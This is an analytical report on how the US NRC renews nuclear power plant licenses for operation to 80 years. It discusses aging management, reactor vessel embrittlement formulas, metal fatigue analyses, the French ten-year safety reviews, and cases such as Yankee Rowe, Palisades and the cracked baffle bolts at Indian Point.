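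Under section 54.29, the NRC can approve the renewal only if it has reasonable assurance that the plant will continue to operate in accordance with its current licensing basis, given what the owner has done or will do about aging and time-limited analyses. Environmental requirements apply separately. The NRC does not have to find that the plant meets the standards for a new reactor, or that it complies with its licensing basis on the day of the decision. If the owner's assessment reveals a problem that affects the current term, the owner must correct it under the existing license, outside the renewal review.

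### Why the NRC narrowed the rule in 1995

The 1991 rule depended on owners identifying "age-related degradation unique to license renewal", meaning forms of aging that occur only after year 40. This proved unworkable because aging such as steel corrosion begins before the original license expires. The NRC later acknowledged that nobody had identified any form of aging unique to the extended term.

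Two plants, Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts and Monticello in Minnesota, were to be the first applicants, with funding from the Energy Department. In November 1992 lawyers sent the NRC a paper with the views of Monticello's owner on how to make the process workable. The NRC staff eventually proposed revising the license renewal rule. Taylor (1994), in *Proposed Amendment to the Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal Rule*, told the Commission that the revision was meant to give more credit to owners' existing programs, remove ambiguities between the rule and its published explanation, and make the process more efficient and predictable.

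The revised rule dropped the troublesome phrase and excluded active parts as a class. It also dropped the requirement to consider everything with an operating limit in the technical specifications, which had brought in weather and earthquake instruments. Owners no longer had to identify every mechanism of aging, a task the NRC feared could become an "open-ended research project". Instead, they had to manage the effects of aging, such as a thinning wall or a crack. Illinois's nuclear safety department objected that nobody can manage an effect without some understanding of its cause. The NRC partly agreed, and said owners who found degradation would have to look for its cause before correcting the problem.

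Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained that no new discovery about aging or safety had prompted the change. The record partly supports this, because most of the NRC's stated reasons came from its difficulties applying the rule. But the old phrase rested on a mistaken view of aging, and removing it made the rule more accurate as well as easier to use.

Excluding active parts was riskier. It relied heavily on the maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, which would not take effect until July 1996, more than a year after the revised renewal rule. The maintenance rule requires owners to monitor whether maintenance keeps important equipment working. The NRC had adopted it partly because inspectors found that some owners failed to establish why equipment broke, so the same failures recurred. By the time of the revision, the agency had completed only five pilot inspections under it. The delay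 did no harm, because no plant received a renewed license until 2000.

In *Aging Management Briefing Report*, Chockie and Gregor (2006) recommended that Norway's petroleum regulator draw on the American approach for lessons about aging offshore installations. They reported that a review without a hearing took 22 months under the revised rule, over a year less than under the original rule.

### Does oversight keep the licensing basis adequate?

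The argument so far depends on the claim that the existing licensing basis is good enough. In 1990 the NRC proposed to write this claim into the regulations, as a general finding that the original judgments of adequate protection still held. It dropped the finding from the final rule and used the accompanying explanation to state its confidence in the licensing basis instead. It cited a staff report, NUREG-1412, which described how regulators had dealt with major safety issues over the years. Such a history can show that the process has often worked, but not how much it has missed.

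Critics offered examples of problems they thought NRC oversight had missed, including unstable power in boiling-water reactors, valves that might not work under accident conditions, hydrogen explosions and flooding through floor drains. The NRC answered that its own staff had identified all of these problems and that corrections were complete or under way, so the examples proved that oversight worked. This answer is weak because it would prevent any problem documented by the NRC from counting against its oversight. The critics took their examples largely from NRC documents, and the agency already knows about any problem recorded there.

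Public Citizen also wanted the NRC to collect each plant's licensing basis and check that the owner complied with it. Otherwise, the group argued, the public would have to judge a renewal application without that context. The NRC replied that the documents were already on the docket and that aging could affect only the parts concerning physical equipment. It did not claim that every plant complied at all times. Its inspectors examine samples and expect to find violations. The dispute matters to opponents of a renewal because they can normally raise at a hearing only the matters that the NRC reviews.

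Both sides could cite Yankee Rowe. Its owner was preparing to apply for renewal when doubts about the condition of the reactor vessel became acute, and it retired the plant rather than demonstrate that the vessel still complied. The NRC saw this as the owner's economic decision and as evidence that regulation could act against a plant during its current term. To a critic, it suggested that close examination finds problems that routine oversight has not addressed. Owners could conclude that preparing for renewal might make them lose the years left on their current licenses.

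The best early test of the claim was the Systematic Evaluation Program. In 1977 the NRC began reviewing the designs of ten of the oldest operating plants on about 90 topics. The plants generally needed corrective action on 27 of those topics, and the agency expected other plants of similar age to benefit from improvements as well. By 1991 it had fully resolved four of the 27 and judged one more too minor to pursue. It decided that none of the other 22 required immediate action, put them into its ordinary process for ranking safety issues, and did not require owners to address them in a renewal. The program therefore supports the NRC's view that old plants were not in urgent danger, but it counts against the agency's further claim that a formal review against current requirements "would not add significantly to safety".

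### What reaches an old plant, and what doesn't

The NRC's main reply is that it doesn't have to wait for renewal to impose new requirements. It can impose them on every plant at once by rule or order. Such a change to an existing plant is called a backfit, and the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, governs when the NRC may require one.

The NRC must require any change that is necessary for adequate protection of the public, whatever it costs, and may consider cost only in choosing between ways to achieve that protection. An improvement beyond that level generally must increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify the expense. Some regulations therefore have grandfather clauses that exempt older plants. According to the 1991 Federal Register notice, these plants are exempt either because they have an equivalent solution or because the NRC regards the measure as an enhancement that only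 new designs need. So an old plant can satisfy every requirement that applies to it and still lack features that the NRC would require in a new one.

The length of a license affects this calculation. Suppose a modification costs $10 million and prevents an average of $400,000 of harm a year. Over 20 remaining years of operation it prevents $8 million of harm and fails the cost test, but over 40 years it prevents $16 million, ignoring any discount for later years, and passes. The NRC recognized the problem and reviewed 249 generic safety issues it had resolved by October 1990. It had required no backfit for 139 of them. Only three seemed worth reconsidering for a longer term. The agency confirmed its decisions on two, and the third, on supplies of medicine to protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, was already under review for other reasons.

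That is fairly strong evidence that 20 more years would have changed few decisions. But the exercise considered operation to 60 years, and the NRC now applies the same rule, Part 54, to renewals up to 80 years. According to the NRC, Turkey Point 3 is due to begin its last 20-year period in July 2032.

The response to the 2011 Fukushima accident shows both the strengths and the limits of the backfit system. In March 2012 the NRC ordered all US plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling and to install better water-level instruments in their spent fuel pools. Owners met the first requirement largely with portable pumps and generators. The NRC also ordered sturdier containment vents at 31 boiling-water reactors with older containment designs. The orders applied regardless of a plant's age or renewal status, without waiting for a scheduled review.

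NRC staff also wanted to require filters on those vents, to trap radioactive material during a core melt. The Commission declined to order them in 2013 and ended work on a possible filtering rule in 2015. In 2019 it issued a permanent rule on extreme accidents, but a three-to-two majority removed a draft requirement that owners protect the emergency equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards. The majority preferred to consider such upgrades plant by plant. As a result, every plant had new hazard calculations, but not every plant was required to build to them.

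### The ten-yearly review and the French case

Most other countries with nuclear plants add a periodic safety review, normally every ten years. The IAEA's guide, SSG-25, lists 14 subjects to review, including the plant's design, its actual condition, aging, accident analysis, external hazards, staffing and emergency planning. The owner compares the plant with current standards and practice on each subject, then considers the shortcomings together, since several small ones may add up to a serious weakness. The owner then proposes reasonable and practicable improvements, and the regulator decides whether they are enough. The plant doesn't have to match a new one in every respect, but the owner has to identify the differences and justify those that remain.

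France has gone furthest with this at its 32 reactors of 900 megawatts electric, most of which started up around 1980. French reactors have no fixed license term, so the regulator decides at each ten-year review whether and how the reactor may keep operating. For the fourth review, which takes these reactors past 40 years, the regulator used the safety goals of the newest French design, the EPR, as its reference. In February 2021 it set the conditions for all 32 to continue operating.

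The most striking conditions concern an accident in which the core melts through the vessel, which engineers in the 1970s did not design the plants to handle. The owner, EDF, has to modify the area beneath the vessel so that the molten fuel spreads out and water can cool it before it erodes through the concrete base. EDF must also install another system to remove heat from the containment without venting it to the air. Other conditions cover cooling of the spent fuel pools and a set of specially protected equipment meant to survive earthquakes and floods beyond the original design. Under the American approach, such measures would usually count as enhancements, and each would have to pass the cost test.

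In 2020 EDF put the cost of its 2014 to 2025 overhaul program at €49.4 billion, or nearly €0.9 billion for each of the 56 reactors then in service. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the safety review, because the program covers the whole fleet and includes replacing worn-out equipment, which EDF would have had to do under any system of regulation. Tricastin 1 became the first reactor to receive its individual approval in the summer of 2023, and the work on all 32 was due to continue into the early 2030s. Because some modifications follow years after a reactor's main inspection, a French reactor may run for part of its fifth decade without improvements that its regulator has already decided it needs.

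France also had advantages that the United States lacks. One company owns all the reactors, and they follow a few standard designs, so EDF can spread the engineering for one modification over dozens of units. American reactors have many owners and more varied designs, and some sell power in competitive markets, where an expensive list of improvements could force them to close. The IAEA's guide allows countries to deal with safety issues continuously instead, if their programs are broad and rigorous enough to achieve the same result. American regulation plausibly meets this condition for urgent problems, which it can address faster than a ten-year cycle would. It is less likely to meet the condition for the small differences that gradually accumulate between an old plant and a new one, because no step in the American process requires anyone to add them up. Renewal would be the natural time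 to do this, but the NRC's proposed 40-year renewal term would make renewals less frequent.

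## Recalculating analyses that assumed a 40-year life

Section 54.3 of the NRC's regulations sets six conditions that make a calculation a time-limited aging analysis, which the owner must resolve at renewal. The analysis must concern equipment within the scope of renewal, consider the effects of aging, and depend on a period set by the license term, such as 40 years. The owner must have relied on it in a safety decision, it must bear on whether the equipment can do its job, and it must be part of the current licensing basis. A fatigue study that an owner made only for its own planning doesn't count, and neither does a calculation that covers a single fuel cycle.

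The analyses that do count vary widely. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Subsequent License Renewal* (2025) for Dresden 2 and 3, two boiling-water reactors in Illinois, includes analyses of reactor vessel brittleness, loads on an overhead crane, loosening of jet pump bolts, and radiation damage to polyurethane foam beside the containment shell.

Section 54.21(c)(1) gives the owner three ways to resolve each analysis. The owner can show that the existing analysis still holds for the new term, which happens when the original assumptions were conservative enough. The owner can also project the analysis to the end of the new term and show that the result meets the limit, or show that it will manage the effects of aging on the equipment throughout the new term.

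V.C. Summer, a pressurized-water plant in South Carolina, used all three approaches in its application to run until 2062, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Subsequent License Renewal* (2025). The owner kept its existing analysis of the valves that protect a cold vessel from excess pressure. It projected its analysis of sudden cooling to year 80. It committed to submitting new limits on pressure and temperature during startup and shutdown through a later license amendment. An owner that chooses to manage an effect shows how it will track the effect and act in time, but it has not yet shown that the margin will hold in year 80.

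### Counting cycles of metal fatigue

The analysis of metal fatigue is the simplest of the common ones. Each time a plant heats up, cools down or trips, its pipes and vessels expand or contract, and enough repetitions will start a crack. For each type of event, engineers divide the number they expect by the number the metal can endure, then add up the fractions. The sum is the cumulative usage factor, and its design limit is 1. The expected number of events is based on a 40-year life.

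Designers often assumed far more events than a plant goes on to have. V.C. Summer's owner counted the events from first operation to the end of 2019 and projected them to 80 years at the same average rate, and the totals stayed below the design totals. The projection would be too low if events had become more frequent, so NRC staff checked the events whose projected totals came closest to the design totals, and found that they had occurred less often in the last ten years than over the plant's lifetime. The owner could therefore keep the existing analysis for the main piping. For the vessel, the steam generators and several other components, it will keep counting events and act before they reach the assumed number.

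The fatigue design curves came from tests in air, but later tests showed that metal in hot reactor water cracks after fewer cycles. Analysts correct for this by multiplying the usage factor by an environmental factor. Suppose a nozzle has a usage factor of 0.30 in air and an environmental factor of 4. Its corrected usage factor is 1.2, which is above the limit. If the owner's records then show that the nozzle will go through only 60 percent of the events assumed in the design, its usage factor falls to 0.18 in air and 0.72 after correction. The nozzle now meets the limit because its events were counted more accurately, which is an example of margin recapture.

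A result of 1.2 wouldn't mean that the nozzle had cracked, since the design curves include large allowances for scatter in the test data. In 1999 the NRC decided that the effect of water did not justify new requirements during the first 40 years. But its calculations suggested that pipe leaks would become more frequent with longer operation, so it told owners to address the effect at renewal, which goes beyond the original licensing basis.

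### Brittle steel and cold water

The reactor vessel is a harder case because its steel changes with age. Neutrons from the core knock atoms out of place and help traces of copper gather into tiny clusters, which make the steel harder to stretch. The steel is tough when warm and brittle when cold, and radiation raises the temperature at which it changes from one to the other. Engineers track this rise with a number called the reference temperature, which may be around 0 °F in a new vessel and well over 200 °F decades later.

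In normal operation the vessel is at about 550 °F, where even old steel is tough. The danger comes from an accident that floods the vessel with cold water. The inner surface cools while the metal behind it is still hot, so it can't shrink freely and is put under tension. Pressure that stays high or rises again adds to the stress. The Federal Register's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) explains that the vessel may then fracture if brittle steel already contains a flaw. This combination, known as pressurized thermal shock, is a concern for pressurized-water reactors, whereas in a boiling-water reactor the pressure falls as the water cools.

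A broken vessel would also defeat the emergency cooling systems. *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022), a report by NRC staff, notes that such a failure exceeds what those systems are designed to handle. The plant has backups for most other equipment, but for the vessel it depends on preventing failure.

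### The embrittlement formula

Since 1985 the NRC has limited the reference temperature that a vessel may reach by the end of its license. *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* (eCFR, section 50.61) sets the limit at 270 °F for plates, forgings and axial welds, and 300 °F for circumferential welds. Axial welds run up the side of the vessel and circumferential welds run around it. The limit is lower for axial welds because pressure pulls about twice as hard on a crack that runs up the side.

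The owner calculates the reference temperature for each weld, plate and forging near the core:

$$RT = RT_{\text{initial}} + M + CF \times f^{\,0.28 - 0.10 \log_{10} f}$$

The first term is the reference temperature of the steel before any radiation. The last term is the shift that radiation causes. In that term, *f* is the neutron dose at the inner surface of the vessel, in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter, and *CF* is a chemistry factor that the owner looks up using the copper and nickel content. *M* is a margin for uncertainty, equal to twice the combined standard deviation of the initial value and the shift. For welds the rule sets the standard deviation of the shift at 28 °F, so *M* is 56 °F if the initial value is well known.

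The next table shows several cases for a hypothetical axial weld, along with the two governing results for V.C. Summer. The weld has an initial value of 0 °F, a margin term of 56 °F and a chemistry factor of 150, which corresponds to about 0.16 percent copper and 0.6 percent nickel.

| Case | Dose *f* | Shift | Margin term | Reference temperature | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Illustrative weld* | | | | | |
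| 40 years | 3 | 194 °F | 56 °F | 250 °F | 270 °F |
| 80 years | 6 | 215 °F | 56 °F | 271 °F | 270 °F |
| 80 years, 15 percent more neutrons after year 40 | 6.45 | 217 °F | 56 °F | 273 °F | 270 °F |
| 80 years, half as many neutrons after year 40 | 4.5 | 207 °F | 56 °F | 263 °F | 270 °F |
| *V.C. Summer at 80 years* | | | | | |
| Most brittle plate | – | – | – | 152.5 °F | 270 °F |
| Most brittle circumferential weld | – | – | – | 42.5 °F | 300 °F |

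The example weld passes comfortably at 40 years and fails by about a degree at 80. The first 40 years add 194 °F and the second 40 add only 22 °F, because the curve flattens as the dose rises. For the same reason, a power uprate that sends 15 percent more neutrons into the wall adds just 2 °F. The weld's chemistry matters far more. With 0.05 percent copper, the chemistry factor would be 68 instead of 150, and the weld would reach only about 154 °F after 80 years. Some early vessel makers used copper-coated welding wire to prevent rust, and their vessels have the smallest margins.

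V.C. Summer has one of the larger margins, with 117.5 °F to spare in its most brittle plate. The plant's existing pressure and temperature limits, which run to year 60, assume a reference temperature of 153 °F a quarter of the way through the wall. A better estimate puts the temperature at that depth at 147.7 °F in year 80. Neutron exposure makes the steel more brittle over time, so the decrease must come from revised inputs. NRC staff checked those inputs against the original test certificates. Where the owner couldn't tell which batch of wire had gone into a weld, it used the highest initial value found in any of the vessel's welds.

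The 270 °F figure is a screening limit, so a plant heading past it doesn't automatically have to close. According to the eCFR, the owner must first take all reasonably practicable steps to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the wall, usually by putting partly spent fuel at the edge of the core. Halving the flux for the second 40 years would bring the illustrative weld back to 263 °F. If such measures aren't enough, the owner must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the vessel passes the limit, and the NRC decides case by case whether the plant may keep operating. The owner may also anneal the vessel, heating it for days to restore the steel's toughness. Operators of Soviet-designed reactors have done this, but no US commercial plant has.

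### Surveillance capsules and Yankee Rowe

The formula gives an average for many steels, so owners also test their own. Before a reactor starts up, the owner hangs sealed capsules inside the vessel containing samples of its plates and welds. The capsules usually sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does, so the samples reach a given radiation dose years before the wall. At planned intervals, the owner removes a capsule and sends it to a laboratory, where technicians break the samples with a swinging hammer at a range of temperatures. They find the temperature at which a sample absorbs 30 foot-pounds of energy as it breaks. The measured shift is the rise in this temperature since the steel was new.

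The owner must use the results if they pass certain credibility tests, even if they raise the estimate. The samples must represent the steel that governs the vessel's limit, they must have been within 25 °F of the wall's temperature, and the measured shifts must not scatter too widely around the fitted curve. Credible data replace the chemistry factor from the table and halve the standard deviation of the shift. If the illustrative weld had credible data that gave the same factor of 150, its margin term would fall from 56 °F to 28 °F and its reference temperature at 80 years from 271 °F to 243 °F. At V.C. Summer, the capsule data for the most brittle plate failed the tests. The owner judged that they would have given too favorable a result, so it used the table instead.

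Yankee Rowe, the plant that closed over doubts about its vessel, lacked much of this evidence. The small pressurized-water plant had started up in 1960, and its owner had ended the surveillance program in the early years. Nobody knew how much copper some of the welds near the core contained. The vessel ran cooler than most, which makes neutron damage worse, and its steel lining was built in a way that made the wall hard to inspect for flaws. NRC staff raised these concerns in 1990. In June 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to close the plant immediately. The Commission refused, but its staff remained worried, and the owner shut the reactor down on 1 October 1991. In February 1992 the owner announced that the plant would never reopen, more than eight years before its license expired.

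The cost of finding out whether the vessel was too brittle was enough to close a small plant in a weak power market. Under today's rule, an owner with no usable information on a weld's chemistry must assume 0.35 percent copper and 1.0 percent nickel, which gives a chemistry factor of 272. If the illustrative weld had no records, its reference temperature would exceed 270 °F after about six years. This assumption is harsh, but it gives owners a strong reason to keep samples and records, and it prevents them from counting missing evidence as safety margin.

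### The 2010 rule and Palisades

After 1985 the NRC came to believe that its limits were stricter than the risk required. The analysts who set them had assumed that flaws were larger, and more often at the surface, than researchers later found when they cut up vessels from plants that had never gone into full service. They had also treated a whole region of the vessel as if it were as brittle as its most brittle spot, and had given operators little credit for stopping an overcooling accident.

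Starting in 1999, the NRC recalculated the risk at three plants. Its analysts listed the accidents that could chill the vessel, estimated how often each would happen, and worked out how temperature and pressure would change during each one. They then simulated a large number of vessels with randomly drawn flaws, chemistry and dose, and counted how often a crack went through the wall. They combined these results with the accident frequencies to get the yearly frequency of through-wall cracks.

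This work became section 50.61a, an alternative that owners of older plants may choose. It is based on a through-wall crack frequency of one in a million per year at the 95th percentile of the estimate, which the analysts converted back into temperatures. For vessel walls up to 9.5 inches thick, the eCFR's *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* sets limits of 269 °F for axial welds, 312 °F for circumferential welds and 356 °F for plates.

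The alternative rule's limit for axial welds is almost the same as the older rule's, but the owner no longer adds a margin term, because the simulations already account for the uncertainty. The alternative rule also has its own formula for the shift. If that formula gave the illustrative weld the same 215 °F, the weld would be 54 °F below its limit after 80 years, compared with 1 °F above it under the older rule. To use the alternative rule, the owner must examine the vessel ultrasonically, show that its flaws are no larger or more numerous than those assumed in the simulations, and check its capsule data against the new formula.

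Palisades, a Michigan plant that started up in 1971, was one of the three in the study and later used the rule. Its vessel has welds with a lot of copper. In the mid-1990s its owner expected the vessel to exceed the screening limit around the end of the decade and planned to anneal it. Rearranging the fuel and recalculating the dose then delayed the expected date several times, eventually to August 2017. The owner applied to switch to section 50.61a in 2014, and the NRC agreed in November 2015. Opponents, including Beyond Nuclear, wanted the owner to test more of the capsules still in the vessel. A licensing board refused them a hearing, largely because it considered their complaint an attack on the rule itself, which the NRC doesn't allow in an individual case. Palisades closed in 2022, and its new owner's plan to restart it makes the vessel's condition important again.

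Palisades passed under higher temperature limits, which on balance reflect better knowledge rather than a greater tolerance for risk. The underlying risk target became stricter, because NRC guidance from 1987 accepted about five through-wall cracks per million years and the new rule allows one. The ultrasonic examination also provides evidence about the particular vessel, which the older formula did not require.

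It still used up a conservatism, which is less comfortable for two reasons. First, the risk rises steeply with temperature. By Rudland and colleagues' formula for axial welds, the illustrative weld has a crack frequency of about 3 in 100 million per year at 215 °F and one in a million at 269 °F, so an error of 54 °F in the shift would raise the risk about thirtyfold. Second, engineers have kept finding problems with vessels that earlier studies had missed or misjudged. In the decade before 2022, these included small cracks that break through the inner surface, hydrogen damage inside the steel, and patches with too much carbon. NRC staff found that each posed little risk across the fleet, but they had not assessed the combined effect of several in one vessel.

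### Too little embrittlement at high doses

The shift formula in section 50.61 dates from the mid-1980s, when few samples had received the doses that vessels will reach by year 80. It predicts that the shift peaks at a dose of 25 and then declines, never exceeding 1.57 times the chemistry factor, however long the reactor runs. No physical reason requires steel to behave that way. The formula's developers fitted the curve to the data they had, and using it at higher doses assumes that it still holds there.

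Rudland and colleagues report that the formula begins to predict too little embrittlement at a dose of about 3, which the illustrative weld reaches at 40 years, and that the error becomes statistically significant at 6, which the weld reaches at 80 years. They expect 60 percent of operating US pressurized-water reactors to pass 3 within 80 years of operation, and 25 percent to pass 6. The evidence is clear for plates and forgings, but the staff had too few high-dose weld samples to draw a conclusion about welds. They also found that about 19 percent of all measurements fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, rather than the expected 5 percent or so, which means the formula is less precise than the NRC's guidance implies.

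To judge the consequences, the staff recalculated the embrittlement of about 200 materials from 21 reactors, using a newer formula from the standards body ASTM that fits the high-dose data better. For the materials that govern a vessel's limit, the calculated reference temperature rose by up to about 60 °F for plates and forgings and 40 °F for welds. Many welds at lower doses were calculated to be less brittle than under the older formula. V.C. Summer would remain well inside its limit even if the reference temperature of its most brittle plate rose by the full 60 °F.

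The risk of failure from thermal shock stayed low. The highest crack frequency in the sample under either the ASTM formula or the one behind section 50.61a was 63 in a billion per year, against a limit of 1,000 in a billion. This is more reassuring about the fleet than about any single estimate, because the two formulas' results differed by a factor of more than 600 for the vessel with the highest figure. The section 50.61a formula gave 63 in a billion for that vessel, while the ASTM formula gave less than 0.1 in a billion.

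Ordinary shutdowns worried the staff more. Owners use the same shift formula to set pressure and temperature limits for cooling a reactor down, and if the formula underestimates the shift, those limits are too loose. In simulations, a pressurized-water reactor followed its limits exactly and cooled at the fastest permitted rate. The chance that an existing crack would go through the wall exceeded one in a million once the formula's estimate was 20 to 50 °F too low, depending on the crack. Real cooldowns are gentler, and when the staff simulated 42 of them, the chance stayed below one in a million for most.

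Capsule tests should reveal such errors at each plant, but the NRC lets owners postpone them, and many have. Some plan to test only one more capsule, at the dose the vessel will have received by year 80, and current rules don't require even that. There may therefore be no measurements for the years when the formula is least reliable. Rudland and colleagues estimate that at a plant with only a few low-dose samples, the error could exceed 150 °F by year 80, and that the crack frequency could then exceed one in a million per year. They had no evidence that any plant was in that position. An industry program should supply 27 more high-dose measurements after 2028.

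In March 2022 the staff asked the Commission for permission to write a rule that would require more capsule tests and correct the formula for high-dose vessels. The commissioners voted between April 2024 and July 2025, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025), and the Commission backed the plan on 15 July 2025. The Commission also told the staff not to tie owners to a single formula unnecessarily, and to explore whether AI could analyze existing embrittlement data to supplement future samples, according to an NRC engineer's presentation, *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026). The staff published a white paper with preliminary ideas in June 2026 but had no schedule for a rule. The agency then arranged a meeting for 17 November on new formulas and more flexible surveillance, according to the NRC's *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term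 Operation*.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, had wanted to use the ASTM formula for the opposite reason. It petitioned the NRC in 2019 to allow the formula, arguing that the agency's method was too pessimistic for a vessel that runs relatively cool. The NRC denied the petition in *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels* (2025), eight days after the Commission's decision, saying that the petition contained no new information to support a change and that the existing method was not overly conservative in the cases it had evaluated, including NuScale's design. The same formula can help one plant and hurt another, which is a good sign that the science behind it is sound.

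The NRC has acted on the two discoveries at different speeds. It proposed the rule that helped Palisades in October 2007 and adopted it in January 2010. The staff documented the underprediction in July 2019, and seven years later the agency had not proposed a rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the research behind the 2010 rule took most of a decade and the staff found no urgent danger in the formula's error. But owners had a reason to press for the relief, while a correction would leave some of them less operating room.

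The delay matters more if the NRC adopts its proposed 40-year renewal term. The proposed rule would eventually allow 100 years of operation, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. By 100 years, half of US pressurized-water reactors would have passed a dose of 6. Each approval would rest on projections twice as long as today's, so the NRC would do well to require the extra capsule tests first.

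## Managing aging by inspection

When a plant owner can't calculate in advance that a component's safety margin will last until year 80, it commits to an aging management program of inspection, testing and repair, meant to catch degradation before the component loses its function. Bolts inside the reactor and buried pipes need such programs because no formula predicts when a given bolt will crack or how soon a pipe will corrode through.

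An inspection program can manage aging only under four conditions. Engineers must know how the part degrades so they can choose where to inspect and which method to use. The inspection must be able to detect the damage. The interval between inspections must be shorter than the time the damage takes to grow from detectable to dangerous. Finally, the plant owner must act on the findings.

The interval is easy to work out when the rate of damage is known and steady. For a pipe wall of thickness *w* that wears at a rate *r* and must not become thinner than *w*<sub>min</sub>, the time to the next inspection is

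$$t = \frac{w - w_{\min}}{F \times r}$$

where *F* is a safety factor. Suppose a wall has worn from 0.50 to 0.42 inches in ten years and needs at least 0.30 inches to hold its pressure. At 0.008 inches a year it will reach the minimum in 15 years. NRC's *Technical Bases for Changes in the Subsequent License Renewal Guidance Documents*, published in July 2025, adopts a safety factor of 2 for erosion, which brings the next inspection forward to seven and a half years. Cracks are harder to schedule, because they may take decades to start and then grow quickly.

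### The ten elements of a program

The NRC publishes a catalog of aging management programs, the Generic Aging Lessons Learned (GALL) report, so that each owner doesn't have to invent its own. For each combination of component, material and environment, it lists the aging to expect and a program that NRC staff consider adequate. The current edition for operation from 60 to 80 years is NRC's *Generic Aging Lessons Learned for Subsequent License Renewal (GALL-SLR) Report* (2025). An owner may adopt a listed program if the plant's conditions and operating experience fall within those the staff evaluated. Otherwise the owner must add to the program.

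Every program in the catalog has the same ten elements. The table lists them for the program covering the internals of a pressurized-water reactor, the structures inside the vessel that hold the fuel and direct the flow of water. This program relies on MRP-227, a set of inspection guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body.

| Element | The vessel internals program |
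|---|---|
| Scope of program | Plates, bolts, welds and other parts that support or surround the core |
| Preventive actions | Control of the water chemistry, under a separate program |
| Parameters monitored or inspected | Signs of cracking, wear, swelling and loosened bolts |
| Detection of aging effects | Ultrasonic tests for some bolts, visual examination for many other parts |
| Monitoring and trending | Rules for recording and evaluating results, and the frequency of inspection |
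| Acceptance criteria | Limits for each component; for some bolts, the owner's own technical justification |
| Corrective actions | Repair, replacement or a new analysis |
| Confirmation process | Checks that the owner has carried out the program and that corrections worked |
| Administrative controls | Formal procedures, which the owner updates as the guidelines change |
| Operating experience | Findings from other plants |

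The guidelines reduce inspection work by ranking the parts. Owners first inspect the "primary" group, which EPRI judges most likely to show damage, and inspect an "expansion" group only if they find enough damage in the first. This reduction depends on whether EPRI ranked the parts correctly. The edition cited in the NRC's 2025 guidance covers only 60 years of operation, so an owner who relies on it for an 80-year license must analyze the effects of the additional radiation and temperature cycles.

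### Cracked bolts at Indian Point

Indian Point 2, a pressurized-water reactor in New York State, carried out this program in March 2016. Vertical steel plates called baffles surround its core and keep the cooling water flowing past the fuel. The plant had 832 baffle-former bolts holding these plates to the structure behind them. If enough neighboring bolts break, a plate can shift and damage fuel, particularly under the sudden forces of a loss-of-coolant accident.

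Neutron radiation was already known to make stainless steel prone to cracking under tension in hot water, and French operators had found cracked baffle bolts in the late 1980s. A crack usually starts under the bolt's head, out of a camera's view, so the guidelines called for ultrasonic testing. Owners had to perform the first test after the equivalent of 25 to 35 years at full power, according to an NRC blog post republished by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016).

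At Indian Point, 182 bolts failed the ultrasonic test and 31 visibly stuck out. Another 14 couldn't be tested and were assumed to have failed, bringing the total to 227, or 27 percent of the bolts, according to NRC slides. NRC spokesman Sheehan (2016) reported that the owner, Entergy, replaced 278 bolts before restarting the reactor, and that Salem 1 in New Jersey replaced 189 of its 832 that summer. NRC's *Baffle-Former Bolts* reports that inspections found more degraded bolts than expected.

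The inspection method worked, but the first test came too late. A single test can't establish how fast the bolts are cracking. If the 227 bolts had failed evenly over 30 years of full-power operation, about 76 more would fail in the next ten. If they had all failed in the last ten years, another 227 could fail in the next ten. An earlier first test would have given Entergy two results to compare.

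The industry had also learned most about the bolts in lower-risk plants. In the late 1990s, several owners of smaller Westinghouse reactors examined their bolts, but the designs most at risk turned out to be older four-loop Westinghouse reactors with downward flow behind the baffles and bolts made of one particular steel. The NRC counted seven such US reactors, including both at Indian Point, and judged that none needed to shut down immediately.

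Testing a sample of the bolts would have revealed the problem but not its full extent. With 27 percent of the bolts degraded, the chance that 25 picked at random would all be sound is less than one in a thousand. But the strength of the structure depends on where the degraded bolts are, because each broken bolt passes its load to its neighbors. Only a test of every accessible bolt could show their locations.

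### What Revision 1 changed

Many other programs rely on samples, and the latest revision of the GALL report changed several of them. The NRC (2025) issued Revision 1 in July 2025, after receiving 203 public comments. It reduces the recommended inspection in some places and increases it in others.

The usual sample is meant to give 90 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of a group of components is free of the problem. Twenty-two clean inspections are enough, because 0.9 to the power 22 is just under 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of an accident model. When a component fails inspection, the owner inspects more to learn whether the problem is widespread. For several programs, Revision 1 cuts the number of additional inspections from five or 20 percent of the group, whichever is less, to two or 10 percent.

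The NRC argues that two further inspections can still show whether a problem is local or systemic. That is doubtful for a random sample. If 30 percent of the components are degraded, two further inspections have a 49 percent chance of finding no degradation, compared with 17 percent for five. Picking the most vulnerable components improves the chance of finding degradation, whether the owner inspects two or five.

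Failures can follow a reduction in recommended inspections, as happened with buried iron pipes. In wet soil, some cast iron slowly loses its iron, leaving weak graphite that keeps the pipe's shape. This process is called selective leaching. For operation to 60 years, the NRC had recommended inspecting 20 percent of such components, up to a maximum of 25. For operation to 80 years, it reduced this to 3 percent, up to a maximum of 10, partly because no plant had reported a component that stopped working because of leaching. Two buried fire-protection pipes ruptured at Surry, a Virginia plant, while NRC staff were reviewing its application to run to 80 years. The owner had told the staff that its specifications required a protective coating on these pipes.

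Under Revision 1, owners are expected to justify the smaller sample for buried gray cast iron or return to the larger one. The revision also withdraws the automatic credit for coatings. If a tenth of the pipe sections were degraded, 10 random inspections would miss every degraded section 35 percent of the time, and 25 would do so 7 percent of the time.

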